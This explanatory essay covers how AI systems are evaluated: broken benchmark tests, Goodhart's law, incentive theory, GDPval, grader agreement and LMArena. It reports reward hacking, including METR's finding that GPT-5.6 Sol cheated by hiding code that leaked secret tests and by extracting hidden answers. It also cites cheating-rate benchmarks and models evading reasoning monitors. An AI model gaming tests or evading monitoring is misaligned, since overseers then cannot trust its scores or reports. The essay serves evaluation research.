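
The Decoder points out that OpenAI might have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since leaked answers can make rivals look better. But OpenAI published examples of the faulty tests, and the software is open source, so others can check them.

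OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five for each task, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

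Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, vague descriptions or misleading instructions, which can make good work fail. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, the best pass rate, 80.3%, is too high to come from sound tasks alone. A model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 65.9%, so passes on broken tasks must make up at least 14% of the benchmark. With the agents' lower count of broken tasks, that minimum is about 8%. Some of these passes may reflect good work, but others may come from weak tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers. A single score can therefore be too low on some tasks and too high on others, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

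### What optimization adds

All of these errors can occur when nobody is trying to exploit them, but they become more serious when people or training procedures search for high scores, because the search also finds the errors. Suppose an automatic grader has a glitch that gives full marks to one random attempt in 1,000. Someone who grades a single attempt will almost never encounter it. But if they generate 1,000 attempts and keep the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that the glitch affected at least one attempt, and with 10,000 attempts this is nearly certain. Reinforcement learning would then make attempts like that one more common.

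This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, discussing monetary policy, he observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

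*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier. Software offers an example of each:

- **Regressional:** the measure and the goal are imperfectly related. The program with the best test score out of 100 is probably good, but probably also lucky that the tests missed some of its bugs.
- **Extremal:** the relationship breaks down at the extremes. Shorter programs are often clearer, but the shortest possible program may be unreadable.
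- **Causal:** changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Well-run projects tend to have many tests, but adding 1,000 trivial tests won't make a project well run.
- **Adversarial:** someone exploits the measure on purpose. An agent that finds the hidden tests can write a program that returns exactly the expected answers and does nothing else.

The damage from optimizing a measure depends on how large the measure's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that the form depends on how common very large errors are. If a grader is never off by more than two points out of 100, the essay with the highest mark is still a good one. But if it occasionally adds 50 points to an essay by mistake,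 the highest mark will probably go to one of those essays. A grader's average error is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training target.

### Why weak incentives can be better

Economists have studied a similar problem in how employers pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a homeowner who hires a builder can easily tell whether the work was finished on time, but courtesy and attention to detail are much harder to measure.

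Suppose the builder is willing to put in 10 units of effort for a fixed wage, and the value of the job is the effort spent on speed multiplied by the effort spent on care:

| Effort on speed | Effort on care | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer one kind of effort and can follow the homeowner's wishes, so the job is worth 25. With a bonus for speed, he earns more for every unit of effort he moves from care to speed, so he puts all 10 units into speed and the job is worth 0. A bigger bonus might get him to work harder, but 14 units of speed and no care are still worth 0. The best contract in this model is therefore a fixed wage, even though the homeowner could easily have paid for speed.

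This result depends on three assumptions. The builder must be willing to do some work without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. More effort of one kind must mean less of the other. The unmeasured quality must also be essential, because if the value were the sum of the two efforts, every split in the table would be worth 10 and the bonus would do no harm.

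In less extreme cases, the best incentive is weak but not zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the strength of the reward, α, when a worker has one measured duty and one unmeasured duty:

α = (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>12</sub> / *C*<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>² / *C*<sub>22</sub>))

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured duties. *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> are the rates at which each duty becomes more tiring, and *C*<sub>12</sub> is the extent to which effort on one makes the other more tiring. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

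If the measure is perfect, σ² is 0 and the bottom of the fraction is 1. Setting *B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> to 1 then gives α = 1 − *C*<sub>12</sub>. The reward should be at full strength when the duties don't affect each other and *C*<sub>12</sub> is 0, half strength when they compete and *C*<sub>12</sub> is 0.5, and 1.5 times full strength when they help each other and *C*<sub>12</sub> is −0.5. So the right reward for one duty depends on its effect on the others, however accurate the measure is.

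Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the debate about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested. Some might also cheat, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 when she gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

They also compare fast-food restaurants. Franchisees, who run their own branches, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned branches typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profits. In the model, this is because a franchisee who lets the restaurant decline loses some of its future value, but a hired manager with a sales bonus wouldn't. The pattern fits the model, though it could have other causes.

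An employer can also divide the work, giving the easily measured duties to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else on a fixed wage. A software company could train one AI system to pass tests and have a person write the documentation. This works less well when the same piece of work needs both a quality that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure. For example, the same code has to be both correct and readable, so those two qualities can't be written separately.

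Reinforcement learning has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage, because a model that receives no score learns nothing from its attempts. The closest equivalent is probably to optimize the score less. Developers could stop training early or limit how far the model moves from habits it learned by imitating people, but the model would then also learn less of what the score measures correctly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the design of training rewards to this branch of economics and lists several proposals for limiting optimization.

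### When an incomplete objective does unlimited harm

The builder's work was worthless, but it didn't leave the homeowner worse off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimizing an incomplete objective does active harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The robot keeps increasing its score on the objective for as long as it can.

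Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers put only those in the objective.

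Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the objective and the overall value rise together, so the designers have good reason to think their measure works. Past the middle row, the objective keeps rising while the overall value falls. In the end, the system loses all the remaining diversity and well-being for a tiny gain in revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum.

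In this example the minimum is zero, which limits the damage. Their main theorem gives conditions under which there is no such limit, so that for any level of overall value, however bad, optimization eventually pushes the world below it:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every value *u*, the set of achievable states worth at least *u* is compact, which here means roughly that it doesn't stretch out to infinity. This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less relative to its cost as it grows, along with some technical conditions.
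2. At least one attribute outside the objective can fall low enough. For instance, a community might become hostile and violent instead of merely indifferent.

If the first condition fails, at least some incomplete objectives are not guaranteed to cause harm. If both conditions hold and the objective still leaves something out, a better choice of attributes only delays the harm.

The theorem describes endless optimization of a fixed objective. In practice, developers stop training, and the attributes they leave out of the objective don't always compete with the ones they include. In METR's first study, code that passed the tests had documentation problems about as often as code that failed, which gives no sign of a trade-off, but only four attempts passed, far too few to rule one out. The theorem is best read as a warning about long optimization without supervision, since a short training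 run may stop while the objective and the overall value are still rising together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The robot could leave everything outside its objective unchanged, which is difficult if nobody can list those things. Or the person could regularly revise the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the example, the designers would add well-being before it fell too far. In the model, revising the objective this way reliably improves the overall value if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

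However, the model assumes that the person can see every attribute when revising the objective. The designers left out well-being because it was hard to measure, and for the same reason they might not notice its decline in time. Regular revision helps most with qualities that people can judge occasionally but can't score automatically millions of times, and much less with outcomes that nobody can observe.

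An objective can also include the right things but weight them slightly wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that a small reward for a step toward a goal can stop a system from ever pursuing the goal. An AI tutor, for instance, might earn 20 points when a student passes her exam and one point for every hour she studies. If it then had to wait 100 hours for its next student, helping her pass would earn about 0.2 points an hour, while keeping her studying forever would earn one point an hour. The tutor would therefore score best if she never took the exam.

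### Cheating that undid the measurement

Reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It happens in real evaluations, but at very different rates for different models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, while Grok had a 78% chance. In separate tests by the security company Gray Swan, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

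Training with automatic scores therefore doesn't seem to make frequent cheating unavoidable. But these rates include only the cheating that evaluators detected. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may also teach models to evade the systems that monitor them.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, but couldn't get a usable measurement because the model cheated. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested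 with the same basic agent setup.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

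Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks that were especially informative, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Even under the standard method, any cheating that METR missed would count as a success.

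METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Relying on OpenAI's scores made the evaluation less independent than it would have been if METR had a reliable result of its own. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

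Fixing the known bugs would make the tests harder to exploit, but a more capable model may find others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated time-horizon analysis METR released in November 2026 includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to count an attempt that reaches the right answer by cheating.

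## How do evaluators judge work whose outcome cannot be measured directly?

Suppose a town asks an AI system to write a plan for reducing loneliness among its older residents. The town wants to know how many of them will be less lonely in three years, but it has to decide this month whether to adopt the plan. It could ask experienced social workers to judge the plan. It could check how the system produced the plan, for example whether it consulted local data. Or it could try the plan for a few weeks and measure an early result, such as attendance at a new lunch club.

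Most evaluations of AI on open-ended work judge the product, since this takes only the finished document and someone qualified to read it.

### Comparing, marking and accepting

Evaluators can put the question to a grader in several ways, and the choice affects what they learn.

| Question for the grader | What the answer shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two plans is better? | Small differences between similar plans | Whether either plan is good enough to use |
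| What mark out of 10 does this plan deserve? | How good the plan is, by this grader's standards | Whether another grader would be stricter |
| Would you accept this plan? | Whether a client could use it | How close a rejected plan came |

Evaluators usually find it easiest to compare two pieces of work, such as two plans, because they don't have to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means. But the plan they prefer may still be bad, since it only has to be better than the other one.

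Marks depend on who gives them. If one social worker gives plans an average mark of 6 and another gives an average of 8, a 7 is above average for the first and below average for the second. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting each grader's average from that grader's marks, provided each has marked enough plans of similar quality.

The Remote Labor Index uses acceptance because it is closest to the decision a client has to make. But an acceptance rate means little without a human rate to compare it with, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written code.

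### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses blind comparisons to test AI models on professional work. It covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. These come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they are the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose tasks are mostly digital.

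OpenAI then recruited people who had worked in these occupations for at least four years, and 14 years on average, to write tasks based on their past work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. Other experts reviewed each task about five times before it entered the set. The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them and used those for the main results. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

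The graders for each task came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranked the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and almost 2,000 per model.

Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the writing as it was, so the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who disliked AI-written work could therefore sometimes have recognized it and marked it down on purpose.

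The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the professional's:

| Model | When reported | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

These scores may not be fully comparable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* says that expert human judges graded that model's work, but *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the source of the three April scores, doesn't say who did the grading. OpenAI also has an automated grader for these tasks, whose grades don't always match the experts'.

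More recent models have no published score of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives results on GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* explains that models' work is compared in blind pairs and the results are turned into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,759.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,747.8, so on the usual Elo scale Fable 5 would win about 51.7% of their comparisons. But these ratings compare models only with each other, so they no longer show whether a professional would have done better. OpenAI gave no GDPval score at all when it launched GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission, since OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable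 work.

### What a GDPval score leaves out

A model that loses a comparison with a professional may still have done usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. Another 26% were "bad", or unfit for use, and about half were "acceptable but subpar". In the other 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

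About seven in ten losses were therefore at least usable, so the win rate understates how often a client could have used GPT-5's work. But the win rate also hides the worst failures, because it counts a wrong diagnosis the same as a missing detail. Someone who plans to use a model without checking its work should probably care more about the 3% than the average.

GDPval also gives models more help than many employers would. Graders considered 89% of the requests well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter requests, on average 42% as long, which left out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, company software or talking to other people.

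Every task is one-shot, so a model can't get clarification from the client or revise its work after criticism. The results could overstate how well it would do in an office, where clients change their minds, or understate it, because feedback there would let it fix obvious mistakes.

Appearance affects the scores too. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points after Patwardhan and colleagues made changes that included detailed instructions to check its formatting. Rewarding good layout can be reasonable, because clients want readable slides. But a grader may give layout more weight than it deserves, since a mistake in a spreadsheet formula takes longer to notice.

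The graders also judge the output and may not be able to predict the outcome. A retail executive can tell whether a revenue forecast makes sensible assumptions, but she doesn't know what next year's revenue will be. GDPval is therefore good evidence about whether professionals approve of AI-written work, but weaker evidence about whether the work achieves its purpose.

### Separating judgment from chance

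Two graders who often reach the same verdict may be responding to the same qualities in the work, but some of their agreement will be due to chance. Suppose each grader accepts 70% of the items and they agree on 80%. If each accepted items at random 70% of the time, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the items and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

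κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the two graders, it is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The same 80% agreement can be better or worse than this, depending on how often the graders accept work:

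| Share each grader accepts | Agreement by chance | Kappa if they agree on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

In GDPval, two experts who judged the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count it as half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and the other calls a win or a loss. They don't report kappa because they consider it less suitable for ordered verdicts such as loss, tie and win.

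The agreement rates can still be roughly corrected for chance. If graders prefer the model's work a third of the time and ties are ignored, chance agreement is 1/9 + 4/9, or about 56%. Kappa is then about 0.34 between two experts and 0.23 between an expert and the automated grader. After this correction, the automated grader's agreement with experts is only about two-thirds as strong as experts' agreement with each other, although the uncorrected rates differ by just five points.

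Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to the models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but chance may also explain part of it. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would have agreed about 78% of the time.

Kappa doesn't show why graders disagree, but having them grade the same work again a few weeks later can help explain it. A grader who contradicts her earlier verdict was probably careless or found the decision very close. If she gives the same verdict again but her colleagues still disagree, they probably have different standards. Adding graders helps with inconsistency because careless mistakes tend to cancel out, but if graders have different standards, averaging their verdicts only shows what the majority prefers.

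### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the program chairs of the 2014 conference, describes how they divided reviewers at random between two committees and sent about 170 of that conference's 1,678 submissions to both. The committees made their decisions independently.

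*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%. Such a conference rejects most submissions, so this disagreement affects a larger share of the accepted papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, or about 41, only about 20 would have been accepted by both, and each committee would have rejected roughly half the papers the other accepted. Chance alone would have given an overlap of about ten, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, with a kappa of about 0.31.

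The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found a similar level of inconsistency. The committees agreed even less about which papers were the best. One chose 29 papers for the two most prestigious categories and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. The committees agreed on 94.6% of the 882 papers if those that neither chose are included, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.08.

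This kind of disagreement limits what any score based on the decisions can measure. An AI system that correctly predicted every decision of one 2014 committee would still have matched the other committee on only 74% of the papers. Its perfect score would partly reflect skill at predicting the quality of papers and partly the quirks of one group of reviewers.

The same limit affects GDPval. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair is truly better and that each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

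*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.708

This gives a *p* of about 0.82. A model that did better work than the professional on every task would win only 82% of comparisons, and one that always did worse work would still win 18%. Disagreement among graders therefore makes the best and worst models look closer in quality than they are.

The limit isn't exact, because ties add to a model's score and graders make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is clearly better. But the scores from April 2026 may be close to the highest this method can produce. OpenAI reports that early testers found GPT-5.5 Pro's answers significantly more accurate and comprehensive than those of GPT-5.4 Pro, yet the two models scored 82.3% and 82.0% on GDPval. The testers may have been too generous, but the benchmark may also be unable to distinguish between models this good.

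More graders would raise the limit. If three experts judged each pair and the majority decided, the better work would win about 92% of the time under the same assumptions. This wouldn't help if the experts made the same mistake, for example if all three overlooked a formula error in a well-designed spreadsheet.

### Votes by the public

Expert comparisons are slow and expensive, so some evaluators ask the public instead. The best-known example is LMArena, a website originally called Chatbot Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they are tied, or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people by January 2024.

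The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning. The ratings are the strengths that best fit all the votes, so the site can rank two models that have never been compared directly if both have been compared with some of the same models.

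Leaderboards based on user votes measure which answer people prefer when they read it. For some requests, such as a funny birthday message, this is nearly all that matters, because the person asking is the best judge of whether it made them laugh. But someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together usually can't tell whether the answer is right, and may vote for the clearer or more confident one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well models do on long and consequential tasks.

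Voters also respond to length and formatting. To correct for this, evaluators can add the differences in style between two answers to the formula, as *VisionArena* (2024) did for questions about images:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ*z*)</sup>)

Here *z* is the difference in some feature, such as length, and γ is how much voters care about it. If A and B are equally strong but A's longer answers make γ*z* equal to 0.4, A will win about 60% of the votes. The corrected formula attributes the extra votes to length and gives both models the same strength, whereas an uncorrected one would rate A higher. LMArena's corrected leaderboard adjusts for length, headers, bold text and lists, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). In *VisionArena*, the correction had a large effect on image-captioning requests, and some models, such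 as InternVL, fell sharply in the rankings.

The correction can also remove too much. If longer answers are often more complete, a model that explains things thoroughly loses some of the credit it deserves. The correction covers only features a program can count, so a model that wins votes by flattering people keeps that advantage.

It may be better to prevent bias toward longer answers when collecting the votes. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social skills, gave its graders detailed criteria and required a reason for each preference. The longer answer won 51.05% of the time, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect. But the answers were also short and contained little formatting, which may partly explain the result.

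Companies can also influence the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. The paper also found that the site showed companies' closed models more often than open ones, which gave those companies more data about what voters like.

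Careless votes are another weakness. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that the site's filters catch bots better than they catch careless voters. In its experiments with 55,000 real votes, replacing some with arbitrary votes changed the ranks of the models it tested.

Evaluators' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses votes on fixed versions of models to argue that people have become more demanding. If so, an unchanged model could get more "both are bad" votes every year. Comparisons between two answers are less affected, because a stricter voter is stricter with both. Similarly, acceptance rates for professional work from 2024 and 2026 may not reflect the same standard.

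### Judging how the work was done

Evaluators who examine how work was done can find problems that aren't visible in the finished product. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, it found that some of the passing solutions relied on cheating. Similarly, a social worker who reads only an AI system's finished plan for older residents may be impressed by its statistics, while someone who reads the system's log could see that the system never opened the local survey cited in the plan.

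Judging the process works best when there is good evidence that a procedure leads to good results. If research has shown that a method of counseling helps most patients, the fact that a counselor followed it is reasonable evidence of quality. Nobody knows which procedure works for a corporate strategy, so evaluators using a checklist would mostly reward steps that look diligent.

A sensible step may not have the intended effect. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its formatting, the share of attempts in which it looked at images of its own work rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Looking probably helped, but an evaluator who checked only that the model had looked would have approved many badly formatted files.

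Records of an AI system's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. An evaluator can still check which files an agent opened and which commands it ran, but these show less about why it made a decision.

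### Early measures of late outcomes

If the outcome will be known eventually, evaluators can look for an early measure that predicts it. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies do this, calls a single such measure a proxy metric. The simplest way to estimate the long-term effect is to multiply the short-term effect by a fixed factor. For example, if past changes that raised sales by 10% in the first week raised them by 4% in the long run, a company might multiply every first-week effect by 0.4.

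In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition for when an early measure can replace the real outcome. Let *A* be the treatment someone received, *S* the early measure, *X* what was known about the person beforehand and *Y* the late outcome. The condition is:

P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*)

Prentice's condition requires that, once we know a person's early result and background, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help predict the outcome. Suppose two similar students both score 80 on a test in October, one after lessons that built understanding and the other after memorizing typical answers. If the first student is likely to remember more in spring, the October test fails the condition, because the same score predicts different spring results depending on how the student was taught.

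A single measure rarely meets this condition, so the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed combining several into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome. A school could build one for tutoring in three steps:

1. Take records of former students whose early results and spring scores are both known, and fit a formula that predicts the spring score.
2. Assign current students to two tutors at random and collect only the early results.
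3. Use the formula to predict each student's spring score, and compare the averages for the two tutors.

Suppose the index predicts spring scores as 10 + 0.5 × October score + 4 × days of practice per week. Tutor A's students average 70 points in October and practice three days a week, while tutor B's average 76 and practice one day. Tutor B looks better on the October test, but the index predicts a spring average of 57 points for A's students and 52 for B's.

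*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. Treatments must be assigned as if at random among people with the same known characteristics. The early measures together must meet Prentice's condition. The relationship between early and late results must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

The method has worked well in some businesses. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue from customers over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave statistically indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. But targeting customers by short-term revenue alone was not detectably better than the company's existing policy.

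*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined past experiments at Netflix and concluded that the index was reliable enough to make running many short tests better than waiting for long-term results. A town with its first plan against loneliness lacks the hundreds of earlier experiments that a company like Netflix can learn from, so it would have to guess how lunch-club attendance relates to loneliness three years later.

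### When the early measure improves and the outcome doesn't

An early measure can rise while the real outcome stays the same or gets worse. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when the outcome gets worse. This happened in the trial of GPT-4 in Turkish schools, where students with unrestricted access scored higher in practice but lower on the later exam. Practice scores failed Prentice's condition because a high score earned with GPT-4 was weaker evidence of what a student could do alone.

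*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the paradox can also arise when the early measure and the outcome share a hidden cause. Suppose a streaming service has two kinds of subscribers. Busy people watch two hours a week and 60% of them renew, while people with more free time watch six hours and 80% renew. Across these groups, each extra hour is associated with a renewal rate 5 percentage points higher. If the service then starts playing new episodes automatically and everyone watches two hours more, an index based on this pattern predicts a gain of 10 points. But if people renewed because they had free time, the extra viewing won't increase renewals, and some subscribers may leave because the feature annoys them.

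Random assignment in the new experiment doesn't solve this problem. It shows that automatic play caused the extra viewing, but the link between viewing and renewals still comes from old records, in which nobody assigned free time at random. More early measures, such as the times of day when people watch, can help if they capture the hidden cause.

Expert grades are early measures too, so Prentice's condition also applies to them. Experts learned to recognize good work mostly from examples by people, in which careful formatting and fluent writing often go together with careful thinking. An AI system can produce the formatting and fluency without the thinking, so the same grade might predict a worse outcome for its work than for a person's. To test this, the town and others like it could follow AI-written and human-written plans that social workers had graded the same. If residents covered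 by the AI-written plans were lonelier three years later, despite similar circumstances at the start, the grades would not be a fair way to compare the two kinds of plan.

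## When can a model replace the human grader?

A model grader, a language model that judges another system's output, can mark far more work than human experts can. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate published AI research. Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, while a model grader did it for about $66. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the health summaries that Google shows above its search results. It needed verdicts on 41,180 separate points, too many to check by hand.

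Evaluators can also reuse the same grader on next year's models, whereas a panel of experts is hard to reassemble. But a grader may not give the same verdict twice, so *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, rules out graders whose verdicts match less than 90% of the time across three runs.

### From one judgment to many

If a model grader gave a plan for reducing loneliness a single mark out of 10, it would be hard to tell what the mark was based on. Most evaluators now give the grader a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it judges separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic grading, which gives one overall judgment, from analytic grading, which scores several dimensions, and atomic grading, which reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

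Suppose the town's rubric gives 5 points for using local data, 3 for naming someone responsible for each activity and 2 for including a budget. It also lists sharing residents' medical records without their consent as a fault worth 4 points. If a plan earns those 4 points by avoiding the fault, 14 points are available in total. A plan that uses local data, includes a budget and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14, or 0.79. If it commits the fault, it scores 7/14, or 0.50.

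Another method subtracts 4 points for the fault and divides by the 10 points for good features. The choice of method changes the scores considerably:

| Plan | Avoiding the fault earns 4 points | Committing the fault costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Local data and budget, no fault | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Local data and budget, with the fault | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Blank page | 0.29 | 0 |

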